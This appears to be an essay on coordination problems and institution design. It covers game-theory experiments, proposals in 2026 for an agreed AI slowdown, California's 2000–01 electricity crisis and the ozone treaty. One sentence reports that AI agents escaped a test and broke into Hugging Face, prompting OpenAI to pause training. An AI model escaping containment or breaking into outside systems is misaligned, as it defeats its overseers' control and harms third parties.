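- Roberto Weber, in work published in 2006, began with pairs, let them settle on high effort and then slowly added players who had seen the group's history. Some of these groups grew to twelve people with effort still well above the minimum, which groups that started at twelve didn't manage.
- Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, also in 2006, took groups of four that had become stuck at low effort and raised the reward for coordinating. Effort rose, although large increases worked no better than small ones. When the reward fell again, most of the improvement remained, which suggests that it had worked partly by changing what people expected.
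- Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann, in 2007, let nine players send one another messages before they chose. The messages cost nothing and bound nobody, but they raised effort substantially.

Despite the last result, it may not help for AI companies to announce that they are willing to slow down. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990 that an announcement is informative only if people who don't mean it have no reason to make it. In the minimum-effort game, somebody who plans to choose 1 will earn $0.70 whatever the others do, so they gain nothing by lying. In the first table above, a company that plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival races, so it has a reason to promise falsely that it will slow, in the hope that its rival will too.

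### How numbers matter

Suppose an agreement fails if any member breaks it, and each member complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With two members, the chance that all comply is 0.95², or about 0.90. With fifteen, it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. A designer who can predict each member's behavior with 95% accuracy could therefore do little better than guess whether the fifteen-member agreement will hold.

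Members can do this arithmetic too, which makes a good outcome even less likely. If the minimum-effort game allows only efforts of 7 and 1, choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone doesn't. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. With one partner who chooses 7 with probability 0.95, a player should choose 7. With fourteen such partners, the chance that they all choose 7 is 0.95¹⁴, about 0.49, so the player should choose 1. If the others reason the same way, they also choose 1, and the 95 percent estimate was far too high.

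Companies' decisions are unlikely to be independent, which can make an agreement more or less likely to hold. Companies share investors, customers and news, so they may tend to comply together or break the rules together. If fifteen companies always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 0.95, compared with 0.46 if they chose independently. But moving together is a disadvantage if the agreement can survive a few breaches. Suppose it works as long as twelve of the fifteen comply. The chance of that is above 0.99 if they choose independently but 0.95 if they always make the same choice, and in the remaining 5 percent of cases no company complies and the agreement collapses.

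Companies can also be more tempted to break the rules when others comply, since a company gains most from racing when its rivals have slowed. That pushes the chance of full compliance below 0.46. In the worst case, no two companies ever breach at the same time, so the fifteen 5 percent chances of a breach add up to 0.75, and the chance of full compliance falls to 0.25. If each company is 95 percent reliable, the chance of full compliance can therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95, depending on how the companies react to one another.

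### Making a good outcome possible, and making it the only one

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, theorists start from a desired result and look for rules under which self-interested people would produce it. They distinguish rules that make that result an equilibrium from rules that make it the only equilibrium.

Suppose the government fines any company that races in the prisoner's dilemma above. With a fine of 1.5, a company that races gets 3.5 if its rival slows and 0.5 if its rival races. Both companies slowing is now an equilibrium, because a company whose rival slows gets 4 by slowing too. But both racing is still an equilibrium, because a company that slows while its rival races gets 0. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which A will slow only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow. With a fine of 3, a company that races gets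 2 or −1, so slowing is better in either case, and both companies slow whatever they believe about each other.

A designer who sets the fine at 1.5 can correctly calculate that slowing is stable, yet both companies may still race and pay the fine. A designer who sets it at 3 needs to know the companies' payoffs, but no longer needs to know what each expects the other to do. So designers can make an institution's effects easier to foresee by making the right choice the best one for each actor regardless of what others do. The ozone treaty's limits on trade with countries outside it helped in this way by making it advantageous to join.

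Even in theory, designers can secure only some goals in every equilibrium, as Eric Maskin showed in the 1970s. In practice, a rule backed by a large fine also requires someone with the power to collect the fine and legislators willing to vote for it.

Auctions of radio spectrum show that designers can foresee effects when conditions are favourable. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began selling licences through a format that economists including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had helped to design. It offered many licences at once and kept bidding open on all of them until nobody raised a bid on any. The designers expected that bidders could assemble sets of neighbouring licences and that similar licences would sell for similar prices. They also foresaw that bidders would want to wait and watch, so they required bidders to stay active or lose the right to continue.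 The auctions mostly worked as intended, and the first large sale of mobile phone licences, which ended in 1995, raised about $7.7 billion.

The designers had three big advantages. Bidders had to register and pay deposits, so everyone knew who they were. The rules fixed what bidders could do, and the commission could withhold a licence from a winner who didn't pay. When one of these was missing, results were much less predictable. In 1996 the commission let small companies pay for licences in instalments, and several of the biggest winners went bankrupt, which tied up licences in court for years. In 2000 the Dutch government hoped that its auction of phone licences would repeat the success of Britain's, where thirteen bidders had competed for five licences. It expected nearly €10 billion and got less than €3 billion. Five established operators wanted five licences, and only one weak newcomer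 bid against them. The forecast was wrong because it misjudged who would take part, and the bidding rules had little to do with it.

### The 2026 proposals for an agreed slowdown

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began to propose an institution with almost none of these advantages. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). They wanted those tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but weren't asking for one immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

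Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not stop, and proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
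2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second step, an agreement among companies to slow down, carries legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American antitrust law could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions protect it only in part. So companies that all wanted to slow down might need the government's help before they could safely agree to do so.

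The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. They didn't all endorse the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would let companies use their best models in-house to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

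Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. These measures overlap with Amodei's first step, but none of them limits how fast a company can develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor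 and no single testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. Because the reports go to each company's own board, a company will learn little from them about whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

Voluntary texts can still lead to binding ones. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, suggests four signs that one may: it has a review or expiry date, it prepares for a binding instrument on a stated timetable, it assigns duties to identifiable actors, and it requires some monitoring or reporting. The accord does reasonably well on the last two but badly on the timetable, since it says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Floridi also worries more broadly that every unenforced declaration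 makes people expect less of the next one. If so, a weak accord could make later coordination harder, because coordination depends on expectations.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These steps are useful, but they don't commit either country to develop AI more slowly.

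### Which game are the companies playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because any company or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that risk exists in both tables above. The tables differ in what a company would do if it were sure the others were slowing, which nobody outside the companies knows.

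The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which whether rivals race or pause depends on four quantities: the gap between leader and follower, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these quantities, the two sides may both pause, both race, or face a coordination problem in which both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. In a fourth game, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Since two of the quantities are matters of opinion about a technology that doesn't exist yet, a frightening accident could change which game the rivals are in even if the rules stayed the same.

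By Aumann's argument, the chief executives' endorsements don't show which game the companies are playing, since a company that intended to keep racing would also be pleased to see its rivals slow down. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI unilaterally paused training after its AI agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has put off the main training run of its next model from November to January. According to an article reposted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cared only about staying ahead would not pause or delay training unless something like an accident or weak security gave it a selfish reason to stop for a while.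 According to the same article, which is hostile to Amodei, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of how a company acting alone can change what others do. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice. In terms of the tables, recruits and customers raise the payoff for being careful. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But admitting evaluators slows a company far less than delaying a training run does, and the evidence for the theory is mostly Amodei's own recollection. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports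 that he hopes competitors will adopt the newer measures too.

### What each side predicts, and who would have to join

Amodei predicts that even an extra year or two, if companies used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could achieve this without companies losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead. Axios reports a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing alone would give China the lead. Other critics expect a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a constraint Anthropic puts on itself becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on rivals, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the burden of such constraints will stifle new companies.

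| Predicted effect | Who predicts it | Who would have to join |
|---|---|---|
| The company that slows secures its own models better | Amodei | Nobody else |
| The whole industry gains time for safety research | Amodei | Every leading American company, and in time the Chinese ones |
| China takes the lead | Sceptics whom Axios reports | American companies but not Chinese ones |
| Large companies shut out newcomers | Il Foglio, The American Conservative | Newcomers, because the law makes them |

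Only the prediction in the top row depends little on other actors' choices. If Anthropic spends six weeks on security, its own models should be harder to steal whether or not Google does the same. The industry-wide prediction could easily fail, because a single leading company that keeps going could reach dangerous capabilities at about the same date as before.

The cartel prediction and the safety prediction could both come true under the same law. A law that reached every company would gain the most time, but it would also put the heaviest burden on newcomers. If both predictions came true, supporters and critics would be left disagreeing over whether the safety was worth the loss of competition.

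A law would also reduce the number of separate decisions. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". If Congress bound all the American companies, the outcome would depend on whether the government enforced the law and what China did, rather than on whether each company trusted all the others. Amodei now proposes that the law include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a new frontier model could not autonomously improve its own abilities, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself.

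That would leave two governments, and pairs did well in the laboratory. But those pairs repeated the same simple game and saw the result after every round. Amodei's September essay used Cold War missile limits as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, as The New Indian Express points out, but nobody has a way to measure a rate of self-improvement from a distance. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them from far away. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions. Without inspections, neither government could tell whether the other was keeping its side of the agreement.

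As of 30 November 2026, neither government's proposals for cooperation include a rule limiting how fast anyone may develop frontier AI, and Anthropic's delay binds only Anthropic. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Trump could still veto a bill. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It also reports that he and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks included this.

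### Could coordinated actors choose the outcome at all?

Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure even though no one decided that humanity should take up farming. He identifies three things that could in principle stop such pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers, which would let a group opt out of the competition without being overrun. He finds it hard to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them.

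Amodei's third step is a modest attempt at coordination among states, and on Assadi's argument it may not be enough. If a few capable actors stay out of the agreement and defence is difficult, everyone else remains under pressure. The argument doesn't show that they must give in to that pressure, and how strong coordination has to be will depend on how many actors can build frontier AI.

The minimum-effort experiments also suggest that competition is only part of the problem. The students in the large groups couldn't profit at one another's expense, but they still ended up with the outcome that all of them liked least, because each was unsure what the others would do. Removing the rivalry between AI companies, or between the United States and China, would not guarantee a slowdown, even if all of them wanted one. They would also need a way to see that the others had slowed.

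## California's electricity market, 1996–2001

In the 1990s, California's electricity reformers wanted a market in which every power company would do best by offering electricity at roughly its production cost, whatever its rivals did. This was meant to ensure that the cheapest plants always ran first. The market worked tolerably for two years. Then power became scarce, and sellers could earn far more by withholding some of it.

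For nearly a century, three private utilities had supplied electricity to most of the state: Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. Each owned power plants and wires in its own area, and the California Public Utilities Commission set its prices. By 1993 those prices were among the highest in the country, and industrial customers were demanding change. The commission proposed a competitive market in 1994, after several commissioners had visited Britain to study the one created there in 1990 (Joskow 2001, *California's Electricity Crisis*). The legislature wrote most of the plan into law in 1996.

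### The design and its promises

The market opened in April 1998 and had five main parts:

- The power exchange. This nonprofit auction house took bids from buyers and sellers for each hour of the next day. The price at which supply met demand applied to every sale in that hour.
- The grid operator. A second nonprofit ran the transmission lines, bought reserves, and bought or sold power at the last minute to keep supply equal to demand.
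- The sale of power plants. To stop the utilities from dominating the market, the state ordered the two largest to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants in California. All three eventually sold all of theirs.
- The frozen retail price. For up to four years the utilities could charge no more than in 1996, which left about $65 per megawatt-hour for the electricity itself. A megawatt-hour is roughly what an American household uses in a month.
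- Daily purchases. The utilities had to buy whatever their own remaining plants and contracts didn't cover at that day's or that hour's price. When they asked in 1999 to sign longer contracts as protection against price rises, the commission refused, and it later allowed only a few.

The drafters meant the price freeze to help the utilities by keeping retail prices up for a few years. The utilities had built nuclear plants that couldn't pay for themselves in a competitive market. Officials expected wholesale power to cost about $25 per megawatt-hour at first, rising to about $30 as spare capacity ran out. By buying at $25 and selling at $65, the utilities could pay off their old investments, after which retail prices would fall. Households and small businesses got a 10 percent cut immediately, which the utilities financed through cheaper borrowing. The drafters made no provision for the freeze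 holding retail prices down. Joskow writes that nobody raised the possibility of wholesale prices going above the regulated level.

They also expected most customers to move to new suppliers. Customers accounting for only about 12 percent of demand did, so the utilities had to buy far more power at daily prices than planned.

### From scarcity to bankruptcy

Until April 2000, wholesale prices stayed close to the forecast, although Joskow estimates that design flaws raised them by perhaps 15 percent. In March 2000, the California Energy Commission still projected prices of $28 to $35 for that year and beyond.

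Several problems then coincided. Hot weather and a growing economy raised demand across the western states. Rivers in the Northwest ran low, so there was less hydroelectric power for California to buy. Natural gas became much more expensive. The state had added no new plants since the early 1990s, partly because investors were waiting for the reformers to settle the rules. Under a separate environmental scheme, power plants around Los Angeles also needed tradeable permits for their nitrogen oxide emissions. As the plants ran harder, the price of a permit rose nearly tenfold between April and September, which added $30 to $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from an ordinary gas-fired plant there.

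Scarcity also made it profitable for a company to withhold power, even without conspiring with its rivals. Suppose a company can produce 1,000 megawatts at a cost of $40 per megawatt-hour and the price is $60. It earns $20,000 an hour. If it shuts down 200 megawatts while its rivals have plenty of spare plants, they replace the lost power at about $61 and its profit falls to $16,800. But if only a few very expensive plants are left, the price may jump to $150, and the company earns $88,000 from the 800 megawatts it still sells. In most markets customers would respond by buying less, but Californians had no reason to because their own price was frozen.

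The table below compares the average price on the power exchange in 2000 with an estimate of what the price would have been if no seller could influence it. The estimate comes from *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002).

| Month in 2000 | Actual price ($ per megawatt-hour) | Estimated competitive price |
|---|---|---|
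| April | 27 | 32 |
| May | 47 | 40 |
| June | 120 | 54 |
| July | 106 | 59 |
| August | 166 | 76 |
| September | 115 | 77 |
| October | 102 | 68 |

PG&E and Edison were buying at these prices and selling at about $65. By September they were pleading with the commission to end the freeze. It refused, perhaps because of what had happened in San Diego. The freeze there had ended at the start of the year, so the local utility passed the summer's prices on to its customers, who protested so loudly that the legislature capped their price at $65 too.

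Officials hoped for relief in the autumn, when demand falls. But from November as much as 35 percent of the grid operator's generating capacity was out of service. The owners blamed breakdowns after a hard summer and the installation of pollution controls, while state officials suspected that some of them were withholding power. In December the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale prices, introduced a cap of $150 that sellers could exceed if they showed that their costs justified it. A generator could get around the cap by selling to a trader, who resold the power and reported the purchase price as a cost. Prices rose to about $400, and the utilities were soon losing $50 million a day.

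In January 2001 PG&E and Edison stopped paying their bills. Suppliers refused to sell to the two utilities, the power exchange closed, and the grid operator had to impose rolling blackouts on several days that winter and spring. The state began buying power itself. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 6 April. By the end of May the state had spent about $8 billion and had signed contracts, some lasting twenty years, for about $50 billion more. Retail prices rose 30 to 40 percent in June.

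Forecasters then became too pessimistic. The grid operator had predicted hundreds of hours of blackouts for that summer, but wholesale prices fell sharply in June, and power for later delivery soon cost much less than the state had just agreed to pay.

### How much of the rise came from market power

A seller has market power if it can profitably push the price above the competitive level. Borenstein and colleagues tried to separate its effect from that of scarcity, for every hour from June 1998 to October 2000:

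1. They calculated the running cost of each fossil-fuel plant in the grid operator's area from its fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance and emission permits, and ranked the plants from cheapest to dearest.
2. They removed plants at random, in line with each plant's usual rate of breakdowns, and repeated this 100 times.
3. From total demand they subtracted what nuclear plants, dams and imports had supplied, allowing for the fact that lower prices would have attracted fewer imports.
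4. They took the running cost of the last plant needed to meet the remaining demand, and averaged it over the 100 repetitions. This was the competitive price.

The cost of market power is the gap between the actual and competitive prices, multiplied by the amount of power sold at market prices. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in June to October 1999 to $8.98 billion in the same months of 2000. Borenstein and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the increase to market power, 21 percent to higher production costs, and 20 percent to extra profit for the owners of cheaper plants. Those owners would have made this extra profit even under full competition, because every seller receives the price needed to cover the costs of the most expensive plant in use.

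These figures are approximate. The estimated competitive price for April 2000 is above the actual price, probably because the grid operator was paying some plants under separate contracts. The method also counts confusion and bad judgement as market power. But Borenstein and colleagues mostly chose assumptions that would understate market power. They also found almost none in the winter and early spring of 1999 and 2000, when power was plentiful, so they are unlikely to have missed a large cost of generation. Joskow and Ed Kahn made a lower estimate, attributing about a third of the wholesale price from June to September 2000 to market power, while Borenstein and colleagues attribute about half of spending from June to October to it. On either estimate, market power was a major cause of that summer's high prices, but fuel costs and scarcity would have made power expensive anyway.

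Sellers' behaviour didn't change much between 1998 and 2000. At any given level of demand on the state's fossil-fuel plants, sellers' margins were similar in all three years. But in the late summer of 2000, imports were little more than half their level a year earlier, and average demand on those plants rose from 5,690 to 10,007 megawatts. Market power had already accounted for a quarter of spending in the market's first summer. A dry year in the Northwest was bound to come eventually, though nobody in 1996 could have known it would be 2000.

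### What the designers knew

An electricity market needs monitors who can freeze prices quickly or reclaim excess profits afterwards, because a shortage can give a seller market power within minutes. California had four monitoring units, two with three official members each and two with seven to twelve staff. The units couldn't see all the data and had almost no enforcement power.

In *The Organizational Roots of Market Design Failure* (2021), the sociologist Rilinger asks why the designers recommended this when their own models required strong, permanent oversight. He read filings, transcripts and board papers in three archives and interviewed 36 economists, engineers, lawyers and administrators. Because the interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, he used them only to supplement the documents.

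He finds that the designers had the knowledge they needed. Several had published papers on how fixed demand and limited capacity create market power. Joskow, the MIT economist who later wrote the account of the crisis, told a hearing that market power could arise even with a relatively large number of suppliers. Yet PG&E's position on oversight, which Joskow presented, was that a three-year programme should collect data for regulators to use. The head of one monitoring unit remembered joining in 1997, less than a year before the market's planned opening, and learning that nobody had designed the monitoring yet.

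Rilinger traces the mistake to how the utilities organised the work. They set up a steering committee and twelve teams, which later multiplied, and the governor's office wanted the market open by January 1998. Teams working on different parts of the system had little contact. The market experts fell into three groups:

- Auction designers wrote the bidding rules. Among them was Robert Wilson, who had also worked on the spectrum auctions. They worried a great deal about sellers gaming the system, but they thought good rules and software would prevent it.
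- Engineers designed the grid operator. They knew that a power system needs constant control, but they applied this to the flow of electricity and expected sellers to go on bidding their costs, as they had under regulation. If something went wrong, they could telephone the generators and ask them to change course.
- Industrial economists studied who would own the plants. They expected companies to exploit any weakness, but they thought of market power as a fairly stable feature of an industry, so a monitor would have time to write a report and FERC would have time to act on it.

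Between them, the groups that designed California's electricity market knew that sellers would exploit any opportunity, that conditions on the grid could change in minutes, and that rules might not fit every technical detail. Anyone who believed all three would have wanted strong monitors, but each group knew only part of this and concluded that light monitoring would be enough.

The steering committee, which met every two or three weeks with perhaps fifty people in the room, should have caught this. But its members discussed oversight as a broad question about the whole market, with no clear way to tell whether an answer was right. Since all three groups gave the same answer, nobody had cause to compare their reasons. Rilinger uses the term "structural abstraction" for when managers discuss a problem in such general terms that they don't notice disagreements that a specific task would expose.

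He supports the argument with a later episode. In May 1998 prices in a small market for reserve power jumped to figures such as $9,999. Neither the engineers nor the economists could make sense of the data. This time managers saw that, and they put both professions into one working group, whose members taught each other with small examples on paper. The group worked out that sellers had market power because the control room needed certain reserves at any price, and it devised a new test for detecting that power.

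This knowledge was general and partly in print, and a small group could assemble it once its members had a reason to talk, unlike the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought no authority could collect. The episode is weaker evidence for structural abstraction in particular. Rilinger identified only four designers who took part in both periods, and by 1998 the market had visibly failed, which may have focused managers' attention more than any change in how they framed the problem did.

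A few experts at Perot Systems, a subcontractor on the market's software, worked out without prompting how sellers could exploit the design, and tried to sell the insight to power traders. At the hearings that followed, one of them said that his game came from the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Cournot and "is taught in every university in the United States".

### Rival explanations

Drought, heat and expensive gas account for much of the rise in prices, but they can't explain the collapse on their own, because neighbouring states had them too. Utilities in those states supplied most of their customers from plants they still owned, so the wholesale price affected them much less.

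Fraud also played a part. According to Rilinger, twenty years of litigation have established that dozens of sellers, including Enron, drove up prices by gaming the software and withholding supply. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that bad regulation encouraged this behaviour. That seems right, since a company could profitably withhold power without deceiving anyone.

Political compromise explains much of the design. Joskow describes committees of interest groups combining pieces of rival plans into a system of unprecedented complexity. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) reports that reformers used the phrase "Soviet-style central planning" to dismiss calls for the grid operator to play a larger role in coordinating the market. Those calls were not about monitoring sellers.

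Rilinger doubts that politics explains the weak monitors, because regulators had asked the designers to testify as independent experts and the utilities, as buyers, stood to lose most from high prices. The point about the utilities is less convincing for 1996. They still owned their plants then, and their designers were offering the monitoring programme to calm fears about the utilities' own market power, so the utilities had some reason to prefer a weak monitor. Rilinger presents his account as a way of looking at the case and doesn't claim to have found the single cause.

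The wholesale market centred on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland had a similar purpose and survived. Its sellers may have had market power too. Mansur's *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* reports that a common method puts production costs in the first summer after restructuring at least 13 percent above the competitive level, though Mansur thinks the method exaggerates the loss because it ignores constraints on how plants run. But most utilities in that market had kept their plants, so when prices rose they gained as sellers much of what they lost as buyers. According to Harvard Magazine, only California's electricity reform combined complete reliance on short-term purchases with deregulated wholesale prices and fixed retail prices. The eastern market also never lost imports on California's scale, so it didn't face as hard a test.

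The comparison suggests that market power and scarcity made electricity expensive, and that the price freeze and the ban on long contracts then made the utilities buying it insolvent. Weak monitoring probably did more to prolong the crisis than to cause it. Stronger local monitoring units might not have been enough to shorten it, though, because FERC had the authority to intervene and largely ignored the warnings it received from 1998 onwards.

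### The four questions

1. The designers said that wholesale power would cost $25 to $30 per megawatt-hour, that the utilities would recover their old investments within about four years, and that retail prices would then fall.
2. The wholesale forecast held for two years. In the first four months of 2001 the price averaged more than $300, and by that summer customers were paying much more than in 1996.
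3. Joskow writes that many analysts predicted problems but "nobody predicted" a mess on this scale. The documents from before the crisis support him. The monitoring units had reported market power since 1998, and Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2000), in *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, calculated that it had raised the cost of power purchases by about 16 percent. Yet in the same year Borenstein and Bushnell, in *Electricity Restructuring*, named "keeping the lights on" as the most notable success of restructuring in general. The people watching most closely were right about the direction of the problem and badly underestimated its size.
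4. A dry, hot year with expensive gas exposed a market that gave sellers an incentive to withhold power and gave the largest buyers no protection. More research would probably not have prevented this. Before 1998, somebody needed to ask the three groups of designers why each thought light monitoring would be enough. After 1998, FERC needed to act on what the monitors told it, and the state commission needed to let the utilities sign long contracts when they asked.

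## The ozone treaty and the carbon credits for HFC-23, 1987–2016

California's reformers based their price freeze on a forecast and had no quick way to change the policy when the forecast proved wrong. The diplomats who met in Montreal in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer also had poor forecasts, but they wrote a treaty that its members could tighten as they learned more. Ten years later, the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change created a market in which makers of a related chemical could earn money by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas. The market's supervisors could also correct its rules, but they did so slowly and at great expense.

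### What the 1987 treaty required

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, but in September 1987 researchers still disagreed about the cause. American negotiators had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze.

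They settled on half. The original text, which the British government later published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limited each industrial country's CFC consumption to:

- its 1986 level from mid-1989
- 80 percent of that level from July 1993
- 50 percent from July 1998, unless a large majority of members voted to drop this step.

Halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze. Developing countries that used very little of either could delay compliance by ten years.

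Halving CFC consumption would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. The negotiators planned for the chance that their limits were wrong. The preamble made elimination the "ultimate objective". Members had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels on the science, technology and economics.

### The adjustment clause

Countries normally change a treaty by amending it. An amendment can take years to ratify and binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal negotiators kept this procedure for adding new chemicals but made it much easier to change the limits on chemicals already in the treaty.

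Under the adjustment clause, the secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they account for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limit normally takes effect six months after formal notice. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by their parliaments, so a government that objects can only leave the treaty.

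Members soon needed the clause. In March 1988 a panel of scientists concluded that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the Antarctic losses, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Meetings in London and Copenhagen then set these limits for industrial countries, with exceptions for a few essential uses:

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
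|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Cut by half from 1998 | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | None from 2000 | None from 1994 |

Both sets of changes took effect in less than a year. Members agreed the London changes on 29 June 1990, and *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that they entered into force on 7 March 1991. The Copenhagen changes bound every member from 22 September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

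### Why countries joined

A clause that binds every member does nothing about countries that stay out. The economist Barrett (2000) points out that no state has to join a treaty and that nobody can reliably force a member to comply. A country outside the ozone treaty could have benefited from everyone else's cuts while its own factories took over the business that members gave up.

The treaty addressed this by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing listed products that contained them. From 1993, a member had to count any CFCs it exported to non-members as its own consumption. Non-members could avoid the import bans by showing that they were keeping to the treaty's limits.

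In his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that such trade restrictions create a coordination problem with a tipping point. A non-member loses little trade while few countries are members, but loses most of the world market once most have joined. The treaty also didn't take effect until at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to join knew the restricted market would be large. The OECD describes the treaty's use of trade restrictions as novel and reports 163 ratifications.

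Trade limits weren't the only reason countries joined. China and India stayed out until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. It is hard to say how much of the treaty's near-universal membership came from the threat of trade limits and how much from the fund.

Barrett also doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that strong restrictions attached to a treaty like Kyoto might lack credibility and legitimacy, and he prefers separate but linked agreements for individual gases. A government can refuse to import a few chemicals fairly easily, but fossil fuels are used to make almost everything it imports.

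### What the treaty cost and achieved

Early forecasts of the cost of phasing out CFCs were too high. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency expected that halving CFC use within ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the plan was to end production by 1996, yet the estimate had fallen to $2.45, the economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges reported in 1997. Companies developed some substitutes in two years after expecting to need eight or nine. The 1993 figure was also an estimate, so the actual cost may have differed. The Multilateral Fund had paid out $3.63 billion in developing countries by the end of 2021, according to *Polluting the Protocol* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

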